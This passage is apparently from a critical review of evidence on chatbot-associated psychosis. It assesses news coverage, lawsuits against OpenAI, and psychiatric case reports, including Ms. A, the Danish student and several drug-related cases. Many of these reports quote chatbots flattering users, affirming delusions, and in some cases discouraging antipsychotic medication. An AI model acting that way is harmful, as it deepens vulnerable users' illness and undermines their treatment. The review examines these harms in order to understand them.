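| "Contributed to" | 14 of 61 |
| "Caused" | 5 of 61 |
| *Outcome* | |
| Death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Psychiatric hospital admission | 12 of 61 |
| *Other explanations explicitly noted* | 4 of 71 |

The articles' evidence supports claim 1 quite well but the other claims poorly. More than half of the articles had some record of the conversation, but only one relied on police or medical documents, which a doctor would want before judging when the illness began. Worse, the articles rarely mentioned other explanations. The person's psychiatric history was unreported or unknown in 38 of the 71 articles, and only 8 said that the person had none. When an article doesn't mention a history of psychosis, the person may have had none, the family may have preferred not to mention it, or nobody may have asked.

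Reporters use "alleged" for legal reasons as well as to express caution about the evidence. A newspaper that writes that a chatbot "allegedly" drove a man to his death is attributing the claim to whoever made it, and has not necessarily weighed the evidence and found it inconclusive. Of the 61 articles, 45 named the AI system's behaviour as the main cause, so the coverage as a whole was less neutral than its frequent use of "allegedly" suggests.

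Chung and colleagues searched for articles published since November 2022, but every article they included dates from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The set therefore leaves out the *Rolling Stone* article, the June articles about Torres and Allyson, Futurism's first stories and the original profile of Irwin. The researchers describe their dates as a period of intensified media attention. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if a researcher used a search engine that puts recent news first and stopped at the hundredth result. The dates also affect what the articles are about. By mid-September the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were already suing OpenAI, and more such suits followed in November. At least 42 of the 71 articles refer to a lawsuit. A review of the spring stories would probably have found less about legal action and more about wives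 worried for their husbands.

The percentages are also shares of articles, even where the wording suggests people. The abstract describes the 35 suicide deaths as a share of 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases in total, so the 61 must be articles. If one death led to ten articles and nine hospital admissions led to one article each, ten of the nineteen articles (53%) would be about a death, although only one person in ten had died. The same problem affects the figures for age, sex and choice of chatbot.

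The study's searches also covered suicide, self-harm and mental breakdown as well as psychosis, and its outcome categories do not separate psychotic users from the rest. Its 36 cases are therefore not a count of AI-associated delusions, since a teenager who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot without losing contact with reality would be included.

### How a case becomes news

Editors prefer stories that are serious, new and possible to document. Each preference is reasonable but distorts the picture of who gets ill.

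The clearest bias in the press stories is toward severe cases. Of the 61 articles that Chung and colleagues coded for severity, 40 concerned a death, including 19 of the 21 about minors and 17 of the 35 about adults. This difference does not show that chatbots are deadlier for children, because many families speak publicly about a child only after the child has died. If a 15-year-old spends a month believing that a chatbot has chosen her and then recovers, her parents have good reason to keep it private, and the case is unlikely to appear in a newspaper.

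Novelty affects claim 3 in particular. Reporters are more likely to write about an accountant with no psychiatric history who comes to believe that he is trapped in a simulation than about a man with schizophrenia who once received messages from his television and now receives them from ChatGPT. Suppose that chatbots affirm the delusions of 100 people, of whom 80 have been psychotic before and 20 have not. If reporters write about 1 in 20 of the first group and 1 in 4 of the second, they will publish four stories about people with earlier illness and five about people without it. People with no earlier illness would then make up more than half of the published cases but only a fifth of the actual ones. Klee stressed on the KQED podcast that the delusions were happening to people with no diagnosis such as schizophrenia. He may be right that such people exist, but their share of the news stories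 doesn't show how common they are.

Chatbot cases are easier to document than other cases of psychosis. A ChatGPT user may leave thousands of pages of conversation that a reporter can quote, whereas someone who becomes convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him leaves no transcript of their supposed threats. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit also gives journalists a ready-made narrative, identifiable people and documents, which makes the most extreme outcomes more visible.

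The best-known chatbot is also likely to appear most often, even if it is no more harmful than its rivals. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that nearly all of a handful of reported cases involved ChatGPT, which is also the most widely used chatbot. Showing that ChatGPT was more dangerous than the others would require comparing the number of cases for each chatbot with the number of people who used it for similar conversations.

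Publicity then brings in more cases. Futurism asked readers to get in touch if they or a loved one had been through a crisis involving AI. At the *Wall Street Journal*, one story led to another over several months. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Online Journalism Awards' description of the series, says that the Irwin profile drew wide attention. The reporter, Julie Jargon, then received a tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, that led the paper to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. Coverage of that case brought another tip, about Jonathan Gavalas, who had fallen in love with a character produced by Google's Gemini and later took his own life. Newspapers should follow up tips like these, even though doing so inflates the count of cases.

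In August the *Journal* also searched thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public and found dozens with delusional content, according to Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis About Antichrist, Aliens*. This method doesn't rely on families contacting a reporter. But a reader usually can't tell from a log alone whether the user was ill, joking or writing fiction, and people who make their conversations public are hardly typical users.

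### The lawsuits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. They included Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had believed he had made a mathematical discovery.

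Lawsuits of this kind provide more detail than most news stories. The complaint, the document that opens a case, names the user, gives dates and quotes conversations. The quotations deserve some trust because OpenAI can check them against its own records, and a lawyer who invented one would risk losing the case and being penalized by the court. If a complaint quotes ChatGPT telling a man that his delusion is true, it is reasonable to believe that ChatGPT produced those words, which is solid support for claim 1.

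The complaint is a much less reliable source on what made the plaintiff ill. To win compensation, he has to argue that the product injured him. His lawyers have little reason to dwell on an uncle with schizophrenia, or on three weeks of poor sleep before the first long conversation. They may present the hundreds of messages he sent in two days as a measure of what the chatbot did to him, but a man in a manic episode would send that many whatever had started the episode.

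The same caution applies to claim 5. Plaintiffs in product liability cases generally benefit from showing that the product was defective, so their lawyers will blame the chatbot's design, including its tendency to flatter. They would do this whether flattery caused most of the harm or the user had spent weeks steering the model towards the replies he wanted. The complaints are therefore almost no help in determining which happened.

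OpenAI's filings are also written to win. In the earlier suit over the 16-year-old's death, the parents alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that they had quoted his chats selectively, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since each side quotes the parts that help its case, and several months of chats can include both a hundred referrals to a crisis line and some terrible replies.

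None of the seven suits appears to have reached a trial by October 2026, so their allegations remain unproven. A trial could produce better evidence than any newspaper has had, because a court can order the release of complete logs and medical records, and each side can question the other's experts. A settlement would probably keep much of that material private. Even a verdict for a plaintiff would mean only that a jury thought the product had more likely than not contributed to one person's injury.

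*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions or paranoia. Anyone can submit such a complaint without a lawyer or a chat log, so these complaints deserve about as much weight as the relatives' accounts in the press.

### The press noticed first

Journalists found the pattern months before medical journals had case reports, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Without press accounts, Morrin and his colleagues would have had no cases to review in July. Chung and colleagues defend the use of news reports on similar grounds.

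Reporters also quickly obtained chat transcripts, the evidence most specific to these cases. Hill had 2,000 pages of conversation between Torres and ChatGPT. A psychiatrist admitting an agitated patient has to make a diagnosis and may never see the patient's chats. Hill's material was therefore better evidence of whether chatbots affirm delusions than an ordinary hospital note.

The press deserves credit for raising the alarm early, but its first explanation may be wrong, and headlines tend to overstate the evidence. Late in 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* asked psychiatrists about the cases, and Futurism covered the results under the title *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025). The article itself says the psychiatrists were wary of declaring outright that chatbots cause psychosis. Keith Sakata repeated his caveat to the *Journal* that the technology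 might not introduce the delusion but accepts what the user says as true and reflects it back. This fits claim 2 much better than claim 3. Joseph Pierre said doctors needed to look more carefully at why a particular person had become psychotic while using a chatbot. That requires a psychiatric history, an examination and some knowledge of what else was happening in the person's life, and reporters could seldom get all three.

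## Psychiatrists' case reports

Psychiatrists' case reports can supply much of the information that the newspaper accounts lacked. By October 2026, doctors had described at least seven individual patients in enough detail to compare them. All had delusions that appeared or persisted during heavy chatbot use. Some of the doctors read the chats, while others relied on what the patient or a parent told them.

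### The first detailed report

The best-known patient, whom *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) calls Ms. A, was treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She was 26, worked in medicine, and had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the report mentions no psychosis in the family. She had worked with large language models and understood them well, but she had never used a chatbot.

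She began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, after a spell on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night asking about it. She gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more, and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT answered that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

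Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared while she was taking the third, cariprazine, along with a sedative for sleep when she needed it. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

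Pierre and colleagues read the logs, which are good evidence for claim 1, that chatbots have affirmed delusions. In them, Ms. A introduced the idea and asked for a mystical tone, and the chatbot rejected the strongest version of her belief but encouraged a weaker one. Her recovery doesn't help us judge the cause, because she stopped the stimulant, slept and took an antipsychotic in the same week.

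Three months later she relapsed. This shouldn't count as re-exposure to the chatbot, which would add two points on the Naranjo scale, because her medication and sleep had also changed. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the cariprazine and restarted both the methylphenidate and the venlafaxine (antidepressants can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder). She had gone back to ChatGPT, which she named "Alfred" and used for therapy and for long conversations about whether a man liked her. Then she slept badly because of air travel. She again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine and left hospital after three days.

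A clean re-exposure would have changed only her chatbot use. Here at least four other things changed. Lost sleep came shortly before both episodes, so it fits the timing as well as the chats do. ChatGPT had also moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this supports the view that the chatbot was more coincidental than causal. Alternatively, a belief that the earlier model had helped to build may have come back when she was tired.

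For the first episode, they conclude that the chatbot clearly had a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. The logs justify this if it means that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions and supplied some of their content, but they can't show that Ms. A would have stayed well without it, after two bad nights on a stimulant. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the report's authors, tells López González about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Nobody thinks that the showers cause the mania. Ms. A's night of chatting could have been a similar symptom, though it also deprived her of a night's sleep.

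Pierre and colleagues had suggested that "deification", or treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, might be a risk factor, and that better AI literacy might protect people. Amandeep Jutla, a doctor at Columbia University, replied in a letter published in the journal that Ms. A already understood the technology and had become deluded anyway. He blamed the companies, arguing that their conversational interfaces, mystical-looking logos and executives' boasts about superhuman ability invite users to see chatbots as oracles. He compared talk of AI literacy to how the gambling industry has drawn attention to problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

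Jutla is right that Ms. A's knowledge did not protect her. Her case gives little support to the rest of his argument, because she was looking for her brother and the report does not connect her belief with anything a company had claimed. He did not dispute the clinical facts, and his letter has no bearing on whether she would have fallen ill without ChatGPT. Pierre's published reply cited a second case report, from New Hampshire, and a first-person *Newsweek* article by someone who had a breakdown after compulsively making AI images.

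### Drugs and refused medication

That second report was by Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*. Their patient, Mr. A, was a 41-year-old freelance writer on AI who had previously been psychotic after using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He called the police from a hotel because he felt "spooked", and told doctors that "unseen forces" were targeting him for his work. He was writing about "quantum research" and weaponised memes, and used AI tools to answer questions and generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. His father said that Mr. A was working longer and longer hours with AI, hardly sleeping, and using cannabis and steroids again. A urine test and hormone levels supported the father's account of the drug use. Mr. A declined admission and left the emergency department the next day.

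Caldwell and Ho think that AI probably made their patient worse by keeping him awake. That is a reasonable guess, but he may also have worked all night because he was becoming psychotic on cannabis and steroids. They quote no chats, name no chatbot and report no follow-up. Their account contains no evidence that a chatbot ever agreed with him.

Caldwell and Ho also offer working criteria for "AI psychosis". They list five symptoms, such as delusions of persecution or grandeur. The symptoms must arise after the person chats with an AI, and they must relate to AI. Someone with schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT for recipes, and a month later decides that an AI is spying on him, would meet both requirements. The criteria are therefore nearly useless for finding out what caused a delusion, although they do identify what it is about.

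Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin had far better records for the London patient they describe in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The patient was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms plus a liquid preparation, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked to ChatGPT at length for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

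He later gave his doctors a complete transcript of one long conversation. ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and was perhaps "a prototype for what’s next". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. It also gave some more sensible advice, such as not to quit his job without a plan and to get enough sleep. The transcript contains no request for flattery, though Shah and Morrin point out that he could have made one in another chat.

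In its most important replies, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it, citing advice from a chatbot, but agreed to take it after doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks he slept normally again and became less grandiose, but the drugs had also worn off, he was on medication, and his family had taken away his laptop, so nobody can tell whether the ban helped. During a later six-week stay in a private hospital, he stopped olanzapine and kept improving.

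Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness "speculative" and think the drugs are a more likely cause. That seems right about the onset, but not necessarily about his refusal of olanzapine, because a chatbot can delay recovery by talking a patient out of treatment, whatever made him ill.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes such a delay more fully. A 19-year-old man with social anxiety believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis and prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but six weeks later he had hardly improved. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah". A peer-support worker who gained his trust learned that the chatbot had agreed with him that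 all chemicals are poisons and had encouraged him to skip doses.

His team switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They also agreed with him to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only briefly, under supervision. His delusions weakened over about three months. His heavy chatbot use came after the psychosis had begun, so the case is not evidence for claim 3, that chatbots start psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It is quite good evidence for claim 2, that they have worsened particular people's illness, because psychiatrists already know that antipsychotics do not work in patients who skip them. The link between Noah and the skipped doses is the weak point. The report doesn't quote a transcript, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he may also have skipped doses because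 he did not think he was ill. Their account, which they call a "vignette", gives few dates or details.

### A 13-year-old with a fever

The youngest patient had the most confusing symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and intermittent confusion. She had a fast heartbeat, a slight fever and grandiose delusions. She also believed that others could hear her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

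Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said it was "like a replacement friend" and that she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

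Fever with fluctuating confusion can mean an infection or inflammation of the brain, and doctors have to look for that first. The hospital investigated the girl's case extensively and found no physical disease. Aquilina still thinks the girl probably had a viral illness. The girl had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. *Response to the letter to the editor* (Banerjee, 2026) answers a similar complaint about a different report. João Gama-Marques had argued that doctors should rule out secondary psychotic syndromes before they assume a shared "digital" delusion.

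Her manic symptoms resolved within three weeks on olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder. The report's title calls her illness "AI-associated psychosis" and does not mention the bipolar diagnosis. Mood disorders ran in her family, she had been anxious and depressed before, and bipolar disorder often begins in the teens. The diagnosis also explains her later depression, which the chatbot's flattery does not. The chatbot may have brought the first episode forward or made it worse, particularly by keeping her awake, but the evidence that she would otherwise have stayed well is weak.

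### A software developer and a student

Two of the reports concern adults who had no psychiatric history and had taken no drugs. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer with a sickly two-year-old, a demanding job to return to and a husband she found emotionally distant. For about a year she used a chatbot for emotional support, eventually for several hours a day, often late at night. Its answers came to resemble what she wished her husband would say, and she concluded that he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. She recovered over some weeks with an antipsychotic, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy.

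Her delusion was about the chatbot, but there is no sign that the chatbot suggested it or agreed with it. Treuer and Incze quote none of the chatbot's replies. Ordinary sympathetic answers could have been enough to start the delusion in a lonely woman who was sleeping badly. If so, making the chatbot less flattering would be only a partial remedy. Treuer and Incze, like Olisaeloka and colleagues, warn that early illness may lead people to chatbots.

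The case that best supports claim 3 is from Denmark. Doctors posted it as a preprint in August 2026, before peer review. The patient, a man in his twenties finishing his master's thesis, had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and drank little. His physical tests were normal. Three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt it knew him and began to use it intensively.

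Over about four weeks he and the chatbot developed a story about a secret resistance movement called "the Herd", rooted in a force as old as the universe. He came to believe the movement could predict stock markets and so protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged him, tied his ideas to the news and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him. He wandered the grounds of the Danish parliament for two days until the security service asked him to leave. When he began contacting prominent politicians, his family took him to hospital.

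Doctors kept him in hospital against his will and gave him one injection of a sedative. He went home on the fifth day. He never took the prescribed olanzapine, and later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks later he had no delusions, and seven months later he was well and working full time. The doctors had been deciding between a short-lived psychotic disorder and mania. When his psychiatrist eventually read the full chat log, the grandiosity in it settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

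The usual alternative causes are largely absent here, and the log and the family's account place the chats before the delusions. The student is sure he would never have fallen ill without ChatGPT. The preprint concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, but its authors "fully agree" with him. That conclusion is too strong, because a relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and he was at an age when first manic episodes are common and sometimes have no obvious trigger. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, but his family recalled that he was sleeping less than usual when they first noticed a change.

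He also kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs while his symptoms appeared to ease. He was hiding some symptoms, so this is not strong evidence that the chatbot was harmless. But it means he never had a proper trial of going without ChatGPT before he began to improve. The preprint doesn't say when he stopped using it.

One of its two authors, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, was already "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role. This is a reason to discount the authors' confidence about the cause, but it does not affect the medical facts.

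### Comparing the patients

| Report | Patient | Earlier psychiatric history | Other possible causes | Chats | Diagnosis | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Lost sleep, stimulant, antidepressant | Clinicians read the logs | Unspecified psychosis, perhaps bipolar | No lasting delusions after second admission |
| Caldwell and Ho | Man, 41 | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, steroids, lost sleep | None quoted | Substance-induced psychosis | Left after one day, no follow-up |
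| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Psychosis came before heavy use | Patient's account | First-episode psychosis | Weaker delusions after three months |
| Treuer and Incze | Woman, 30 | None | Lost sleep, stress | Patient's account | First-episode psychosis | Recovered over some weeks |
| Shah and Morrin | Man, thirties | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, lost sleep | Clinicians read one full transcript | Substance-induced mania with psychosis | Well after second admission |
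| Aquilina | Girl, 13 | Anxiety, low mood, suicidal thoughts | Family history, likely virus, caffeine, lost sleep | Parents found the log | Bipolar disorder | Depressed two months later |
| Danish preprint | Man, twenties | None | Family illness, other stress | Psychiatrist read the full log | Manic episode with psychosis | Well after seven months |

At least three of the seven patients were manic, and Pierre and colleagues think Ms. A may have been too. Mania can make people send many messages, so long hours of use are weak evidence that the chatbot caused these patients' illness, unless the chat log shows that the heavy use began while the person was still well.

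The student and Mr. A are at opposite ends of the range, and the Naranjo questions show why. The student gets 2 points because the illness followed the heavy use and 1 because clinicians observed it. He gets none for improving on withdrawal, and he never had another episode that could test re-exposure. The rest of his score depends on whether other causes alone could explain his illness. A rater who thinks they could not adds 2 points, for a total of 5 ("probable"). A rater who thinks stress or an ordinary first episode of bipolar disorder could explain it subtracts 1, for a total of 2 ("possible").

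Mr. A loses a point for the cannabis, steroids and lost sleep, and gains one because doctors saw his delusions. His total is also 2 if the rater accepts that his symptoms followed his AI use, but 0, or "doubtful", if the rater decides that nobody knows which came first. So a strict rater of the student and a generous rater of Mr. A would give them the same score, although the student's case has a full log and a clean drug history and Mr. A's has neither. The best thing about the Danish report is its transcript, in which the delusion develops message by message, but this earns no points on the scale.

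One chatbot-linked case has much stronger evidence of toxic levels in the blood. In 2025 doctors reported on a 60-year-old man with paranoia and hallucinations who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on ChatGPT's suggestion. According to PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*, his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he recovered after he stopped taking it. Bromide poisoning explains his psychosis, but his doctors never saw the chats, so the evidence for ChatGPT's role is his own account. If that account is right, chatbot use did start a psychosis in a man who would otherwise have stayed well, but through bad dietary advice, which is not what people usually mean by "AI psychosis".

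### Keith Sakata's twelve patients

Keith Sakata's August post about 12 people who went into hospital was the most widely quoted clinical evidence of 2025, though it was not a case report. It was soon in the news, for example in Harrison Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. Sakata later told reporters a little more about the 12, who, according to AHCJ, were isolated young and middle-aged adults. Isolation is itself a recognised risk factor for psychosis.

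Sakata is unlikely to have made up a dozen patients under his own name, so it is reasonable to believe that he saw 12 people in hospital who were psychotic and had been using chatbots heavily. His account shows that such patients were turning up in hospitals as well as in newspaper stories. He didn't report how many had been psychotic before, how many had taken drugs, what the chatbots had written or how the patients fared after discharge. He may have left this out because a doctor can't post patients' histories on social media, but without it readers can't examine his cases as they can Mr. A's.

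He was also unusually likely to notice chatbot use. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* says that he tests language models for dangerous behaviour and advises on safety benchmarks. A psychiatrist with those interests will ask about chatbots when his colleagues don't and find cases they miss, but he might also attribute more of a patient's illness to the chatbot than they would.

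The claim grew stronger as others repeated it, though the number stayed at twelve. Sakata wrote in his post that he had "seen" these people lose touch with reality "because of AI". By the end of the year, an article copied in the AI Incident Database reported that he had treated twelve patients with "AI-induced psychosis", though it also included his caveat about cause. Ms. A could easily be one of the twelve, because Sakata works at UCSF, as Pierre and his colleagues do, and she probably first went into hospital by the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 replaced the model she had been using.

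### Which patients get written up

Medical journals like to publish the first report of something. Pierre and colleagues described their report as among the first of its kind. Caldwell and Ho knew of no earlier case that occurred alongside drug-induced psychosis, Shah and Morrin thought theirs was one of the first to share the content of the chats, and Aquilina believed hers was the first of its kind. The Danish preprint stresses that its patient, unlike Ms. A, had no earlier illness. These claims may all be true, but a doctor whose patient has had schizophrenia for twenty years and has now added ChatGPT to his delusions can't claim a first. Journals, like newspapers, therefore tend to favour patients with no psychiatric history.

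A case report also depends on a doctor asking about chatbot use. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. About six months after leaving hospital, he read an article in the newspaper *Weekendavisen* saying that it had looked for Danes with such delusions and found none. He wrote to the journalist, who interviewed his psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist read the chat log. Without that article there would probably be no preprint. His case shows that doctors have overlooked some genuine cases and that publicity influences which ones they find.

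Patients must usually agree to publication as well, and for the most informative reports they must also share their chats. People who have recovered and now blame the chatbot are more likely to do both than people who still believe that it revealed the truth to them. The student commented on a draft, and Shah and Morrin's patient wrote a statement for their report, saying that technology had amplified his vulnerability.

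Psychiatrists have little reason to write a case report about a psychotic patient whom a chatbot did not harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* classed 17 patients as having had neutral interactions, compared with 28 cases of AI psychosis. Shah and Morrin's patient later gave his prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. If he had used that model first and gone to hospital a week earlier, a journal would probably not have published his chats.

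Doctors have seen many more cases than they have published. López González reports that Pierre has seen "a handful", of which he and his colleagues have published one in detail. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises accounts from clinicians whose patients thought that romantic interests were sending them secret spiritual messages, or that dead relatives were signalling to them. One account, almost certainly of Ms. A again, describes a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who became convinced after two nights of chatbot use that her dead brother was communicating with her.

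Reviews can make the published record look larger than it is. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) say in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* that they examined 35 clinical cases. They label only four of the 35 entries in their table simply as a "case report", and one of those is the man with bromide poisoning. Other entries include a study of 36,070 users of a therapy app, an experiment from 2005 and a test of ChatGPT on three imaginary patients. They call Augustin's example of a 56-year-old man a "case-based clinical report", although Augustin took it from *The Wall Street Journal*. Another entry is a series of three autistic patients. The details of the oldest, a 30-year-old man with mania and three hospital admissions, match those of Jacob Irwin, whom the same newspaper had profiled.

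## Prior illness, sleep loss and drugs as competing explanations

Nearly every patient in the psychiatrists' reports had a possible cause of illness other than the chatbot, and the same facts usually fit several explanations. In a hypothetical case, a 23-year-old woman has used a chatbot for her coursework for a year. In March she starts talking to it through the night, in April she believes it has chosen her for a mission, and in May she is in hospital. The chatbot may have started her illness or worsened one already under way. It may have supplied only the subject of a delusion she would have had anyway. Or the onset of her illness may have caused the all-night conversations, which epidemiologists call reverse causation.

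| Explanation | Was she becoming ill before March? | Without a chatbot, she would have been |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot started the illness | No | Well |
| The chatbot worsened the illness | Yes | Ill, but less so |
| The chatbot supplied the subject matter | Perhaps | Just as ill, with a different delusion |
| The illness caused the heavy use | Yes | Just as ill |

Some of these can be true together, and Treuer and Incze allow for influence in both directions.

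John Torous wrote his typology with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who brought a patient's perspective. Its catalyst, amplifier and object categories match the first three explanations in the table. Torous's example of the co-author category is Jaswant Singh Chail, a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. According to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026), his chatbot "girlfriend" had told him that his plan was "very wise". The typology has no separate term for reverse causation, which in many cases is the explanation that most needs ruling out.

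Sources also differ on the line between a catalyst and an amplifier. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that a catalyst acts on someone with no previous psychotic illness, and an amplifier on a patient with a documented history. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* instead describes an amplifier as reinforcing early symptoms. If the 23-year-old woman already had unnoticed early symptoms in February, the chatbot was a catalyst under the first definition and an amplifier under the second, so any count of catalyst cases depends on the definition.

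Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort the cases into four groups by the person's condition. Some people may have an ordinary psychotic illness with AI as its theme, and others a mood disorder, such as mania, with the same theme. Some may be vulnerable people in whom AI-related stress has triggered psychosis. The rest may hold strange ideas that a chatbot has reinforced, without being psychotic. Tong and colleagues say that existing reports cannot reliably distinguish these groups. Even a belief that the chatbot is conscious doesn't show which group someone belongs to, since a July 2026 YouGov poll, which Au Yeung and colleagues cite, found that roughly 10% to 20% of American adults think some AI systems are already conscious.

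### The early phase of psychosis

Psychosis usually begins before the family notices it. During the prodrome of a schizophrenia-type illness, a person has weak or passing symptoms and begins to cope less well. Tong and colleagues write that anxiety, low mood and irritability usually appear two to four weeks before the delusions or hallucinations, though some people decline over months or years. A student in this phase may sleep badly, avoid her friends and feel that ordinary events carry some meaning she can't grasp. Tong and colleagues describe one theory that a delusion develops as she tries to explain this feeling, and that isolation makes this more likely because nobody is there to suggest an ordinary explanation.

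According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in the early stages of a first episode often type questions about their strange experiences into search engines, and chatbots can now take the place of those searches. The first odd message in a chat log may therefore record a symptom the person already had.

People who can't sleep have extra hours to fill when their friends aren't answering. Someone becoming manic also needs less sleep, talks fast and has one grand idea after another, and can send a chatbot any number of messages about them. People who have withdrawn from others may still want to talk, and a chatbot is easier to face than a worried relative.

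Torous lists conversations of thousands of messages and a belief that the chatbot is sentient among the risk factors for harm, because they often appear in public reports of harm. But mania could explain the long conversations, and the belief in sentience may already be part of the delusion. Both could be early signs of illness rather than causes of it, in which case they would still be useful warnings.

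The best evidence that people with early symptoms use chatbots more comes from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 25, using a 21-item questionnaire that screens for signs of psychosis risk. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cutoff. Among these higher scorers, 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the lower scorers. They were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46% compared with 22%) and to agree that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions (a quarter compared with 6%).

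The high scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, and not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than thirty minutes. That cutoff is too low to support conclusions about ten-hour sessions. Most of the high scorers will also never become psychotic, since they made up 28% of the sample and only 2% to 3% of British and Australian people ever experience psychosis, according to the University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients ‘living in metaphor’*.

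The survey asked about symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so it can't show which came first, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge. Heavy use may have produced some of the symptoms, or loneliness may have produced both. If even some of the symptoms came first, a study comparing heavy and light users would find more psychosis among the heavy users even if chatbots were harmless. To establish the order, researchers would have to measure symptoms before heavy use began.

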